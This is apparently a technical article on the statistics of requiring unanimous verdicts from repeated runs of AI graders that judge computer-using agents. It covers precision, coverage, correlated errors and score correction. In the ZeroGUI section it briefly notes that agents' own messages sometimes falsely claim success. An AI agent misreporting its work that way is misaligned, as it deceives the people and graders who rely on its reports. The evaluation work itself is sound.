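Under the one-sided rule, a program that stops at the first fail always makes the first call, makes the second with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on. The expected number of calls is

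1 + p + p² + … + pᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − pᵏ)/(1 − p)

For an item with p = 1 the number is simply k.

| Pass probability | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 2.71 | 4.10 |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

If all items in each group were alike, the 1,000 items at k = 3 would need 1,828 calls on average instead of 3,000. In the divided example they would need 1,887, because the items that always pass use all three calls.

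Early stopping also biases any error rates that a team later calculates from the stored verdicts. Fanshawe and colleagues warn of this bias in medical studies where only some patients receive the second test. In the divided example, the program makes about 787 calls on the failed items, and 247 of them return a pass. That is a rate of 31%, compared with a true single-run rate of 20%. The rate is too high because the items that the grader always passes contribute three verdicts each, while most of the others contribute one. The first verdicts alone still give the correct rate.

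### A published guarantee and its independence assumption

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Rautenberg and Schippkus, 2026) proves that repeated calls can make errors exponentially rare. Its procedure uses the same arithmetic as the unanimity rule, though the two differ. It applies to one task with a fixed input, a fixed prompt and a definite test of correctness, and any incorrect answer counts as a hallucination. A model answers N times, each in a fresh context, and each answer is correct with probability c. A judge model then accepts a correct answer with probability s and an incorrect one with probability f.

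If each run is correct with probability c and the runs are independent, all N answers are wrong with probability (1 − c)ᴺ. In one test task, a model had to return the seventh word of a sentence and succeeded 33% of the time. At that rate, ten attempts would all fail about 1.8% of the time.

The second result gives the probability that the judge accepts none of the answers:

(1 − cs − (1 − c)f)ᴺ

Rautenberg and Schippkus call this the failure rate of the procedure, but a low value does not mean that the accepted answers are correct, because the rate also falls when the judge accepts more wrong answers. With c = 0.33, s = 0.75 and five attempts, raising f from 0.25 to 0.5 reduces the failure rate from 6.9% to 1.3%.

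The third result deals with those wrong answers. The judge votes K more times on each answer it has accepted, and the procedure keeps the answers that win a majority and picks one of them at random. Let S and F be the chances that a correct and an incorrect answer win the majority. The chosen answer is a hallucination with probability

(1 − c)fF / (csS + (1 − c)fF)

If the votes are independent and f is below one half, Hoeffding's inequality gives F ≤ exp(−2K(½ − f)²), so the chance F of choosing a hallucination falls exponentially as the number of votes K grows.

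The first result assumes only that calls on one fixed input are independent, which is reasonable given the near-zero correlation that Bay and Yearick measured on fixed problems. The same reasoning applies to the unanimity rule on a single failed item. If p is below 1, the chance that all k runs pass the item shrinks exponentially with k.

The third result also assumes that every incorrect answer has the same f. If the judge accepts some wrong answers nearly every time, adding votes confirms those answers. Suppose it treats incorrect and correct answers like the failed and successful items in the divided example. The average f is still 0.2, but F can't fall below 10%, because the judge accepts one wrong answer in ten on every vote. For 51 votes, the bound would wrongly put F at no more than 0.01%. With c = 0.4, the chance of choosing a hallucination levels off at 15% instead of falling to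 zero.

Rautenberg and Schippkus tested their formulas with 10,000 runs of the procedure on three word-finding tasks, and the results matched. A small language model produced the answers, so the test supports independence between that model's calls. But the judge was a program that randomly flipped the true label with probability 0.25, so its errors were independent by construction and every wrong answer had the same chance of acceptance. The experiment therefore confirms the arithmetic of the third result but does not show that a real judge meets that result's assumption. The exponential bound would hold for a real grader only if every wrong item had a pass probability clearly below one half, which an average of 0.2 does not establish.

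## Measured gains in grading computer-using agents

Two studies of computer-using agents compared a single run of a vision-language grader with several runs of the same grader that must all agree. Requiring agreement raised precision by 1 to 8 percentage points, far less than it would if the runs were independent. One of the studies, *CUARewardBench*, also tested a three-call version of the rule that had much higher precision, but most of the extra gain came from adding a second model.

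### The benchmark and its single graders

The benchmark contains 272 recorded attempts by seven agents at desktop tasks. People labelled 139 of them as successes and 133 as failures. An attempt counts as a success only if the final state matches the instruction and the agent left no harmful side effects. The tasks come from OSWorld, a widely used test of agents on a Linux desktop, and cover ten categories of software, such as Chrome, VS Code and the image editor GIMP. The team excluded tasks that none of its ten agent configurations solved and tasks that eight or more solved, so very easy and very hard cases are missing.

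Annotators also labelled 346 single steps, 182 good and 164 bad. They deliberately picked bad actions that look reasonable and good actions that are not the obvious choice.

Seven vision-language models with 7 billion to 106 billion parameters served as graders. To grade whole attempts, the team used two prompts written by other groups. With the ZeroGUI prompt, the grader describes each screenshot and then decides whether the task was complete at the end. With the SEAgent prompt, it also identifies redundant steps, the first mistake and what the agent should have done instead. The team used a third prompt, from the OpenCUA project, only to grade individual steps.

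| Grader | Prompt | Precision | Negative predictive value | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V (106B) | SEAgent | 82.9% | 77.6% | 77.0% |
| GLM-4.5V (106B) | ZeroGUI | 76.8% | 90.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | SEAgent | 80.0% | 71.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | ZeroGUI | 70.9% | 76.1% | 80.6% |
| SE-WSM 7B | SEAgent | 70.0% | 52.2% | 20.1% |

The stricter SEAgent prompt makes passing verdicts more reliable and failing verdicts less reliable, because a grader that looks for flaws also finds them in successful attempts. SE-WSM is the only model here trained specifically to judge computer use, but its training data covered just 43 Chrome tasks, and it passed only a fifth of the successful attempts. Individual steps were harder for every model to judge, and the best single grader judged 67.9% of them correctly.

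The team then sorted 53 errors that GLM-4.5V made with the SEAgent prompt:

| Type of error | Count | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 19 | 35.8% | The grader notes that the decimal separator is correct, then reverses its conclusion |
| Visual understanding | 16 | 30.2% | It misses that a strike-through stops a few characters short |
| Understanding of actions | 9 | 17.0% | It reports that the agent did not confirm a dialog, when the agent had clicked "OK" |
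| Missing knowledge | 8 | 15.1% | It does not know that Ubuntu has separate settings for enlarging text and magnifying the screen |
| Missing evidence | 1 | 1.9% | No screenshot shows the size of a compressed image |

Only the visual and action errors, 25 of the 53, are misreadings of the screenshots, so a rule aimed purely at hallucination would address only about half of the errors. A second run might also avoid a reasoning error, but it can't supply a file size that no screenshot shows.

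### Two runs of one grader

The benchmark's most direct test of repetition ran GLM-4.5V twice with the SEAgent prompt and accepted only the verdicts on which both runs agreed. The paper gives the results as percentages, but these and the totals of 139 and 133 determine the counts:

| | Both pass | Split | Both fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly succeeded | 91 | 26 | 22 | 139 |
| Truly failed | 17 | 14 | 102 | 133 |

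On average, one of these runs passed 104 successes and 24 failures, a precision of 81.3%. Requiring both runs to pass raised precision to 84.3%, removing 7 incorrect passes but also 13 correct ones. The gain is only 1.4 points over the paper's own single-run result of 82.9%.

Independent runs with the same average pass rates would have left about 4 false accepts instead of 17, and precision would have reached about 95%. The between-run correlation ρ is 0.50 for the successes and 0.64 for the failures, within the range that Zhang and Martinez measured for text judges. An average run made 59 errors, 39 of which appeared in both runs.

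Requiring agreement improved fail verdicts more than pass verdicts. Negative predictive value rose from 75.7% for an average run to 82.3%, because 26 of the 40 attempts left undecided were successes. For single steps, the second run instead raised precision from 69.5% to 73.6% and left negative predictive value at 64.2%.

### The Unanimous Prompt Ensemble

The method that *CUARewardBench* recommends, the Unanimous Prompt Ensemble, does not repeat any call. It combines three different ones:

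1. Qwen2.5-VL 32B with the SEAgent prompt
2. GLM-4.5V with the SEAgent prompt
3. GLM-4.5V with the ZeroGUI prompt

For steps, the third call uses the OpenCUA prompt instead. The ensemble applies the two-sided unanimity rule, so any split stays undecided.

The version of *CUARewardBench* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, reports 88.0% precision and 95.3% negative predictive value for whole attempts, and 83.1% and 86.2% for steps. The October 2025 version reported 89.8% and 93.3% for attempts, and 81.7% and 85.1% for steps. Very few items can produce differences of this size. The earlier ensemble passed 88 attempts, so two more false accepts would have lowered its precision by about two points. The counts below are from the October 2025 version, which has the full breakdown.

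With two voters, the paper's "majority voting" counts one pass and one fail as a fail, which makes it the same as the one-sided unanimity rule. Its "majority" and "strict unanimous" results therefore have identical precision and recall for every pair of voters and differ only in how they treat fails. The paper criticises majority voting for lowering negative predictive value, but its example is a pair, so the criticism applies to one-sided unanimity. Only the three-call ensemble allows a true comparison between the two rules.

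| Calls | Rule | Valid passes | False accepts | Precision | Negative predictive value | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, SEAgent prompt | One run | 107 | 22 | 82.9% | 77.6% | 0 |
| The same, run twice | Unanimity | 91 | 17 | 84.3% | 82.3% | 40 |
| GLM and Qwen, SEAgent prompt | Unanimity | 82 | 9 | 90.1% | 84.2% | 67 |
| All three ensemble calls | Unanimity | 79 | 9 | 89.8% | 93.3% | 94 |
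| All three ensemble calls | Majority | 120 | 27 | 81.6% | 84.8% | 0 |

The last two rows use the same votes and differ only in the voting rule. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority removed 18 of the 27 false accepts, but also 41 of the 120 valid passes. Precision rose by 8.2 points and recall fell by 29.5.

The second and third rows show the effect of changing the voters. Replacing the second GLM run with Qwen cut false accepts from 17 to 9 and raised precision by 5.8 points. Mixing prompts did not help precision in this test: adding GLM with the ZeroGUI prompt removed no more false accepts and caused 3 valid passes to be rejected, which lowered precision slightly.

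Adding the ZeroGUI prompt cut the number of successes that received a unanimous fail from 18 to 6 and raised negative predictive value by 9.1 points. This is plausible because the ZeroGUI prompt is lenient, so an attempt graded as a fail under it probably did fail. But adding the prompt also increased the ensemble from two voters to three. The paper doesn't report a test in which the third call reused the SEAgent prompt, so some of the improvement may come from having another vote.

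### The share of items left undecided

The paper does not report coverage, but it can be calculated from the counts. The ensemble gave no verdict on 94 of 272 attempts (34.6%) and 190 of 346 steps (54.9%).

Precision is of little use for judging the rule without coverage, because a grader that passed one obvious success and left everything else undecided would have a precision of 100%. The ensemble was right on 163 of the 178 attempts it decided, or 92%. On the 94 it left undecided, the majority of the three calls was right 63 times, or 67%. Agreement did separate the more reliable verdicts from the less reliable ones, but the withheld verdicts were still right about twice as often as they were wrong. Discarding the undecided attempts would throw away 54 successes, whereas sending them to a person would take only the reviewer's time.

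Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds, and about half of the attempts in this benchmark were successes. If the ensemble had the same pass rates on the work of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, its precision would be about 68%, so nearly a third of the attempts it passed would be failures. The precision of a single GLM run with the SEAgent prompt would fall to about 54%.

The paper did not train an agent on the ensemble's verdicts, which it lists as a limitation. It notes that the filter might systematically discard valuable training examples, and that a benchmark of finished attempts would not reveal this.

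### ZeroGUI's four-query reward

ZeroGUI, by Yang and colleagues, uses the agreement rule in training. Its agents practise on tasks that a language model generates, so nobody has written scripts to check the results. Instead, Qwen2.5-VL 32B grades each attempt from all its screenshots, returning 1 for success or 0 for failure. The system queries the model four times at temperature 1.0 and rewards the agent only if all four verdicts are 1.

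The ZeroGUI paper's implementation details specify a unanimous vote for the experiments, but other descriptions of this rule differ. The paper's method section allows either a majority or a unanimous vote, one figure caption mentions only a majority, and *CUARewardBench* describes ZeroGUI as a majority method.

Yang and colleagues chose a strict vote because they expected false accepts to do more damage than false rejects. The training method helps to explain this. The agent makes 64 attempts at a task, and the program calculates an advantage for each one:

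advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A positive advantage makes an attempt's actions more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. If 8 of the 64 attempts earn a reward, each of those 8 has an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. A false accept therefore strongly reinforces actions that did not work, while a false reject mildly discourages actions that did work instead of reinforcing them. This asymmetry depends on success being rare. If 56 of the 64 attempts earned a reward, a falsely rejected one would have an advantage of about −2.6.

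To test the design, Yang and colleagues labelled a random sample of attempts by hand and measured several versions of the grader on that sample. They also trained a separate agent with each version and tested the agents on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, the email program Thunderbird and the VLC media player.

| What the grader sees | Vote | Precision | Recall | Trained agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
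| Screenshots and the agent's messages | None | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| Screenshots only | None | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| Screenshots only | Unanimous | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

Voting raised precision by 7.8 points and lowered recall by 10.6. Leaving out the agent's messages, which sometimes contain false claims of success, had already raised precision by 9.4 points without extra calls. With both changes, 38% of the rewarded attempts in the sample were still failures.

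The sample was probably small. The percentages all fit a set with 47 successes (or a multiple of 47), in which voting cut false accepts from 25 to 15 and valid passes from 29 to 24. With 47 successes, the version that saw the agent's messages would have passed 44 failures, so the sample must have contained at least that many. If every failure had been equally likely to pass and the four queries had been independent, voting would have left fewer than 5 false accepts. It left 15, which suggests that this grader, like GLM-4.5V, repeats many of its errors.

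The trained agent's gain of 1.6 points is also uncertain. The comparison gives no margin of error, but in the paper's main OSWorld results, similar agents' success rates had standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.3 points over four test runs. The result is more persuasive because the agents improved each time precision rose, even though recall fell. This suggests that false accepts do more harm than false rejects in this kind of training. The experiment did not include a majority-vote version, so it does not show that unanimity is better than a majority vote.

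A later survey, *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), says the unanimous vote "drastically" reduces false positives, but the percentages in the ZeroGUI paper imply a reduction of about 40%. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), ZeroGUI's grader matched human judgments on 76.60% of 500 attempts, and the team based its own reward on a different grader, WebJudge. The paper compared the two graders as a whole, so its results do not isolate the effect of voting.

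### Tests published in 2026

Very little work from 2026 compares unanimity with majority voting while keeping the grader, prompt and images the same. The older studies do not make this comparison, since *CUARewardBench* ran its repeated grader only twice and *ZeroGUI* tested only one kind of vote.

*OSReward* (2026), the largest recent benchmark of such graders, scores 27 models under one fixed setting in which each model always takes its most likely token, so repeated runs would vary little. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, ran a single-call grader ten times on that benchmark's attempts. Accuracy rose from 82.2% to 83.5% on the full set and from 57.4% to 58.5% on the hard subset, though they do not report how they combined the ten results. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with Claude Opus 4.8 in another single-call grader made much more difference, raising accuracy on the hard subset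 from 57.0% to 69.7%. The graders in *CUARewardBench* and ZeroGUI are older than both of these models, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models, and nobody has shown whether the correlation between runs has changed too.

Sun and colleagues also compared two ways of combining repeated passes of their own verifier, which inspects an Android device's files and settings after the agent has finished. One method, which withholds a verdict when two passes reach opposite conclusions, wrongly failed 2 successful attempts. A majority vote wrongly failed at least 20, but it counted every inconclusive pass as a fail, which probably explains most of the difference. The first method is also looser than unanimity, because one conclusive pass is enough if the others are inconclusive. Each pass chooses its own checks, so the evidence differs between passes.

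*BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement for a phone agent, but it is harder to interpret. The developers found that their grader gave different verdicts on the same attempt, and they moved from one grading pass to five. At the same time, they replaced a single overall judgement with a list of conditions that must all hold, each tied to a particular screenshot. The trained agent's success rate rose from 72.52% to 77.42%, but either change could account for the gain. The report also does not describe how they combined the five verdicts.

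Two studies tested voting with text graders. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) ran one judge up to nine times on the same criteria but tested only majority voting. On coding tasks, the judge was wrong more often than not on 19.8% of the criteria, and majority voting made a wrong verdict on those more likely. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared unanimity with majority voting on 1,000 graded proofs. Unanimity had 11.1 points higher precision and 13.5 points lower recall. That is a much better tradeoff than in *CUARewardBench*, where precision rose 8.2 points and recall fell 29.5, but the three votes on each proof came from different models, so the result may not hold for three runs of one model.

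## What the rule costs in valid results rejected

The unanimity rule rejects few valid successes when the final screenshot shows a large confirmation message. But when the evidence is a small mark, or appears in only one frame out of forty, the grader will sometimes miss it on a run, and a single miss is enough to reject the item.

### Which successes are lost

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares 30 automatic judges on 931 recorded phone sessions and describes the successes they missed. Some judges relied too heavily on the last screenshot and overlooked evidence in earlier ones. Sometimes the change left no visible trace, as when an agent switched an internal setting. Other sessions never showed confirmation of an irreversible step, such as posting or deleting, although the final state was consistent with the step having happened. Judges were also too strict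 when a success looked unfamiliar.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on Windows, where the grader marked agents as failing if they reached the target state and then minimised or switched the window. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), a model picks the best of several attempts at a desktop task. After human review, 12 mistakes remained. Eight of them came from false descriptions of the screen, such as when the model missed fine detail in text, and zooming in helped little.

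The effect of extra runs on these successes depends on p, the probability that a single run passes the item. If no screenshot shows the changed setting and the grader requires one that does, p is close to 0, so a single run already rejects the item almost every time. If p is close to 1, extra runs reject few additional successes. Going from one run to three lowers the chance of a pass from p to p³, and the drop is largest at p = 0.58, where the chance falls from 58% to 19%.

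The losses therefore depend on the type of task. Suppose an agent completes 100 formatting tasks, whose result stays on the screen (p = 0.98), and 100 settings tasks, whose confirmation appears in one brief frame (p = 0.8). The grader accepts about 98 formatting tasks and 80 settings tasks with one run, but about 94 and 51 when three runs must agree. The share of settings tasks among the accepted results falls from 45% to 35%, although the agent completed 100 of each.

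### Auditing the rejected items

Finding the valid results that the rule rejects requires checking the rejected results as well as the accepted ones. In *ManiTaskGen*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) generate tasks for household robots and use vision-language models to discard infeasible ones. To test this filter, they generated 100 candidate tasks in one simulated apartment and had three different models vote on each. Three people then labelled every candidate, including the rejected ones, because "studying only accepted tasks would conceal false negatives".

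| Votes for "feasible" | Candidates | Feasible according to people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 31 |
| 2 | 34 | 29 |
| 1 | 18 | 1 |
| 0 | 15 | 0 |

Dai and colleagues accept a task if it gets at least two votes. This rule accepted 67 tasks, of which 60 were feasible (89.6%). Requiring unanimity would have accepted 33, of which 31 were feasible (93.9%). Precision would have risen by four points, but the rule would have rejected 30 of the 61 feasible tasks, a loss that an audit of only the accepted tasks would miss.

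Nearly all the feasible tasks that unanimity rejects have two votes out of three, so an auditor with little time should label the items with two votes first. The sample should still include a few items with no votes, to find successes that every voter misses. Runs of a single grader would probably split less often than these three models did, leaving fewer items in the middle rows.

### What the last vote costs

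*VERDICT* (Guan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of chemical drawings, shows that the final vote can reject many valid results. It converts pictures of molecules in scientific papers into machine-readable structures. A vision-language model trained for this job and three specialised recognisers read each picture, and two readings agree if they describe the same molecule. The test used 263 journal images with known structures.

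| Required agreement | Images accepted | Coverage | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 4 | 215 | 81.7% | 191 | 88.8% |
| At least 3 of 4 | 137 | 52.1% | 135 | 98.5% |
| All 4 | 59 | 22.4% | 58 | 98.3% |

Requiring unanimity was much more precise than requiring two matching votes, but no more precise than requiring three. Raising the requirement from three votes to four rejected another 78 images, and the majority reading was correct on 77 of them. On two collections of patent drawings, unanimity raised precision slightly, from 95.8% to 97.9% and from 98.9% to 100%, while rejecting about a third of all the images.

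Much of the loss came from one weak recogniser, DECIMER, which read only 37.6% of the journal images correctly on its own. A rule that required its vote could therefore accept at most 99 correct readings. When Guan and colleagues added a fifth recogniser and required four votes out of five, precision was 99.1% and coverage was 42.2%, both higher than when all four original recognisers had to agree.

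These figures do not carry over directly to repeated runs of one grader. The runs all have the same average accuracy, so none is consistently less accurate than the others. Two wrong readings of a molecule also seldom match by chance, as with map coordinates, so even two or three matching votes are strong evidence that a reading is correct.

Tolerating one dissent can also help here. In the earlier example of 1,000 items and independent runs, requiring four passes in five runs keeps 367 valid results and 4 false accepts, compared with 292 and 5 when requiring three passes in three runs. But the benefit depends on the runs being independent. If the grader always passes some of the failed items, four of five keeps 335 valid results and three of three keeps 330, with about 60 false accepts either way.

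The number of valid results lost for each false accept removed measures the stricter rule's tradeoff. The ZeroGUI counts in the table are the smallest that fit the published percentages.

| Source | Change of rule | Valid results lost | False accepts removed | Lost per false accept removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (ZeroGUI) | One run to four unanimous runs | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| *CUARewardBench*, one grader | One run to two unanimous runs | 13 | 7 | 1.9 |
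| *CUARewardBench*, ensemble | Majority to unanimity | 41 | 18 | 2.3 |
| Dai and colleagues | Two of three to three of three | 29 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Guan and colleagues | Three of four to four of four | 77 | 1 | 77 |

The stricter rule is worthwhile only if one false accept does more harm than losing the valid results rejected to prevent it. The number of valid results lost per false accept prevented also depends on how often the agent succeeds, because an agent that rarely succeeds has few valid results to lose. If the agents in *CUARewardBench* had succeeded 20% of the time instead of about half, and the graders' error rates had stayed the same, the ensemble would have lost about 0.5 valid results per false accept prevented instead of 2.3.

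### When a missed fault is the costly error

The balance changes when the grader looks for faults and a missed fault is worse than a false alarm. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) studied such a case, using only text, in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. A language model answered 160 cardiology questions without consulting the guidelines. Software split each answer into single claims, and a smaller model checked them against guideline passages. The positive class is "hallucination found".

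The team tried four ways of retrieving the passages, with three runs of each. They audited all 606 flags by hand, and a physician confirmed 59 distinct hallucinations. A single run caught between 35.6% and 41.2% of these, depending on the retrieval method, while at least one of the three runs caught 71% to 80%. Only about 12% of those were flagged in all three runs, so a unanimity rule would have caught 5 or 6 of the 59.

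Some of this instability came from the answers being checked, because each run began with a newly written one. A hallucination flagged in one run may not have appeared in the next answer. This probably explains why the results are close to what independent runs would produce. At a recall of 41.2%, three independent runs would catch 47 of the 59 hallucinations at least once, as the best retrieval method did. Repeated runs over fixed screenshots would overlap more, so combining them would help less. The 59 include only hallucinations that at least one run flagged, so the true recall is probably lower.

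When a grader is used as an alarm, it is sensible to act if any run raises a flag. The one-sided rule already does this when "pass" means "no fault found", because it requires every run to pass the item. Requiring every run to raise the flag is a mistake, because it misses faults that only some runs find. If each run finds a fault 40% of the time, at least one of three independent runs finds it 78% of the time, but all three find it only 6% of the time.

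Combining flags also combines their false alarms, and only 44.7% to 50.6% of the flags in this study marked real hallucinations. When a person reviews each flag, a false alarm wastes some reading time. But this system rewrote flagged claims automatically, and the rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors left in its final answers. Correcting a claim automatically therefore requires stronger evidence than asking someone to review it. Claims flagged under all four retrieval methods were hallucinations 56.4% of the time, compared with 26.0% for claims flagged under only one. Rewriting only the claims flagged under all four would still alter many that were not hallucinations.

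Masimov and colleagues also audited claims that the checker had accepted. A second model re-examined 300 of them and disputed 11. The physician, who did not know the models' verdicts, reviewed those 11 and 89 of the rest chosen at random, and found 3 errors among the disputed claims and 2 among the other 89. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives an estimated error rate of 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. Without the weighting, the estimate would have been 5%, because the sample deliberately overrepresented disputed claims.

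### How the rule biases a benchmark score

A benchmark usually reports the share of attempts that the grader passes. If the true success rate is θ, this measured rate is on average

measured rate = TPR·θ + FPR·(1 − θ)

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of successes that pass (the same as recall). FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that pass. In the independent example, where 40% of attempts truly succeed, the measured rate depends heavily on the voting rule:

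| Rule | TPR | FPR | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.900 | 0.200 | 48.0% |
| Majority of three | 0.972 | 0.104 | 45.1% |
| Three unanimous runs | 0.729 | 0.008 | 29.6% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the measured success rate is too high when the true rate θ is below FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR) and too low when θ is above it. In the example, this threshold is 67% for one run and 2.9% for three unanimous runs. Requiring unanimity would therefore understate the success rate of almost any useful agent.

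A score can also be nearly right when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. In the version of the example with repeated errors, requiring three unanimous runs gives a score of 39.1%, against a true 40%, because the 70 successes the rule rejects nearly cancel out the 61 failures it accepts.

Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that medical statisticians have used since the 1970s:

θ = (measured rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

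For three unanimous runs, this is (0.2964 − 0.008)/(0.729 − 0.008) = 40%. Lee and colleagues apply the formula to language-model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it to correct a model's estimate of how many pairs of review comments are similar. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) uses estimated error rates to correct the rewards that a vision-based grader gives an agent.

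*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the correction requires TPR to be greater than FPR. Both rates must come from items with known outcomes, graded under the same voting rule as the benchmark. Single-run error rates would give the wrong correction for a score that requires unanimous runs. If the rule leaves some items undecided, the measured pass rate, TPR and FPR must all count them as not passed.

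Uncertainty in the two error rates carries over to the corrected score. With n benchmark items, m₁ labelled successes and m₀ labelled failures, Lee and colleagues give its approximate standard error, where P is the measured rate:

√[P(1 − P)/n + (1 − θ)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)

With 1,000 benchmark items, 60 labelled successes and 90 labelled failures, the corrected score for three unanimous runs is 40% plus or minus about 7.5 points. If those 150 labelled items were a random sample of the agent's own attempts, their labels alone would give 40% plus or minus 7.8 points. For a single agent, the correction therefore improves very little on the labels alone. It saves effort when a team reuses the error rates from one labelled set for many agents.

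Reusing error rates across agents is safe only if the grader makes errors at the same rates for every agent. For example, in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the language model Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates widened the gap to 33.0 points. The judge distinguished right from wrong answers much less well for Gemma (TPR − FPR of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen). Using separate error rates for each model removed the bias towards Qwen but left a confidence interval more than 100 points wide.

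The method that did best in Fiedler's tests starts from the true success rate among the labelled items and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's scores on the full set and on the labelled items. It needs separate labels for each model. On the biology questions, it ranked the two models correctly but overstated Gemma's lead, putting it at about 14 points.

Requiring unanimity can widen such differences between agents. Suppose two agents both succeed 60% of the time, but one leaves its result on the screen and the other closes the program when it finishes. A single grading run accepts each success with probability p = 0.95 for the first agent and p = 0.8 for the second. If we ignore false accepts, the agents score 57% and 48% with one run, a gap of 9 points. When three runs must all accept, they score 51% and 31%, a gap of 20 points.

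Even when error rates are the same for all agents, a majority vote may rank agents better than a unanimous vote. The measured gap between two agents is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. Based on the *CUARewardBench* counts, this factor is 0.66 for the ensemble's majority vote and 0.50 for its unanimous vote. A true gap of 10 points would appear as 6.6 points under the majority vote and 5.0 points under the unanimous vote.

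Correcting a fault detector's reported rate doesn't help when that rate is 0%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies model judges for transaction agents in production, points out that a 0% rate cannot bound the true rate without independent human data. Requiring unanimous alarms makes a 0% rate more likely. If each run catches a fault 20% of the time, three independent runs all catch it 0.8% of the time. A batch with 100 real faults would then have a 45% chance of producing no unanimous alarm.

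### Training data and rewards

A team filtering training data can often make up for a rejected success by making another attempt. In the example with independent runs, a team requiring three unanimous runs would need about 1,235 attempts to get as many valid results as a single run keeps from 1,000. But more attempts alone do not restore the mix of tasks. To restore it, the team has to keep sampling each type of task until it has enough accepted examples, and the data will still lack successes that the grader never recognises.

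When verdicts serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, the average reward is TPR for a successful attempt and FPR for a failed one. Training compares each attempt with its group's average, so the difference between these two rewards guides learning. For this reason, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty reward checkers, uses TPR − FPR as the scale of the training signal. By that measure, the unanimous vote in *CUARewardBench* is worse than the majority vote.

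But ZeroGUI's advantage formula also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when few attempts earn one. This can reverse the comparison in favor of unanimity. With the *CUARewardBench* error rates and large groups, the average advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by 1.32 under majority voting and 1.08 under unanimity if the agent succeeds half the time. If it succeeds 10% of the time, the gaps are 1.49 and 1.55. Unanimity is therefore easier to justify early in training or on hard tasks, and a team could relax it as the agent improves.

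*OS-Themis* (2026), which describes a grader for training computer-using agents, says that giving up a little recall for more precision improves learning when recall is already high. The *CUARewardBench* ensemble hardly meets those conditions, since requiring unanimity cut its recall from 86% to 57%.

Direct evidence on whether false negatives or false positives do more harm is weak. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model on unit-test rewards with artificial errors. The model's best average score was 0.896 with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. Both runs used the same random seed, and the paper concludes that such differences do not establish a general preference for precision.

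Error rates alone also don't predict how training will go. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the checker accepted wrong numerical answers that were close to the right one. When it accepted only wrong answers on one side of the right one, there were fewer false positives at the start but worse results after training, probably because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low. A unanimous vote could have the same weakness if the remaining false accepts all reward the same kind of mistake.

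### Deciding when a robot should move on

A robot that checks its progress repeatedly can recover from a false reject because it checks again a moment later. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, tested a system in which a planner, a vision-language model, gives short commands to a robot controller. A success detector, also a vision-language model, decides when a command is complete and the planner should issue the next one. In simulation, the team corrupted the detector's answers with false positives or false negatives at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%.

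Errors at the 10% rate improved performance slightly. At higher rates, false positives reduced performance drastically, probably because the planner moved on before the robot had finished. False negatives reduced it only moderately.

Repeated checking helps explain the difference, because each check of an unfinished command is another chance of a false accept. At an FPR of 20%, five independent checks produce at least one false accept 67% of the time. If a check accepted only when three independent runs all accepted, the figure would fall to 4%. With a TPR of 0.9, the average number of checks needed to notice a finished command would rise only from 1.1 to 1.4.

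That makes unanimity seem to do little harm, but Hu and colleagues warn that their artificial errors were independent from one moment to the next. A real detector that misses the banana in the bowl will probably miss it again at the next check, and the command may then run for a very long time. In a separate test that issued commands at fixed intervals, setting the interval too long caused timeouts and much lower success on multi-step tasks. Unanimity would add to the delay. If a single run recognises the finished scene half the time, the system needs two checks on average, but it needs eight if three runs must all agree. Each trial in these experiments had a limit of two minutes.

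## Errors that every run repeats

Extra runs can expose an error only if some of them avoid it. In one small study, many errors appeared in every run. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on screening preschool children for autism. Caregivers had filmed the children playing at home for three to six minutes. Specialists had rated 12 of the 43 clips as showing autism and 31 as showing typical development. The team ran each version of its system three times at temperature 0.

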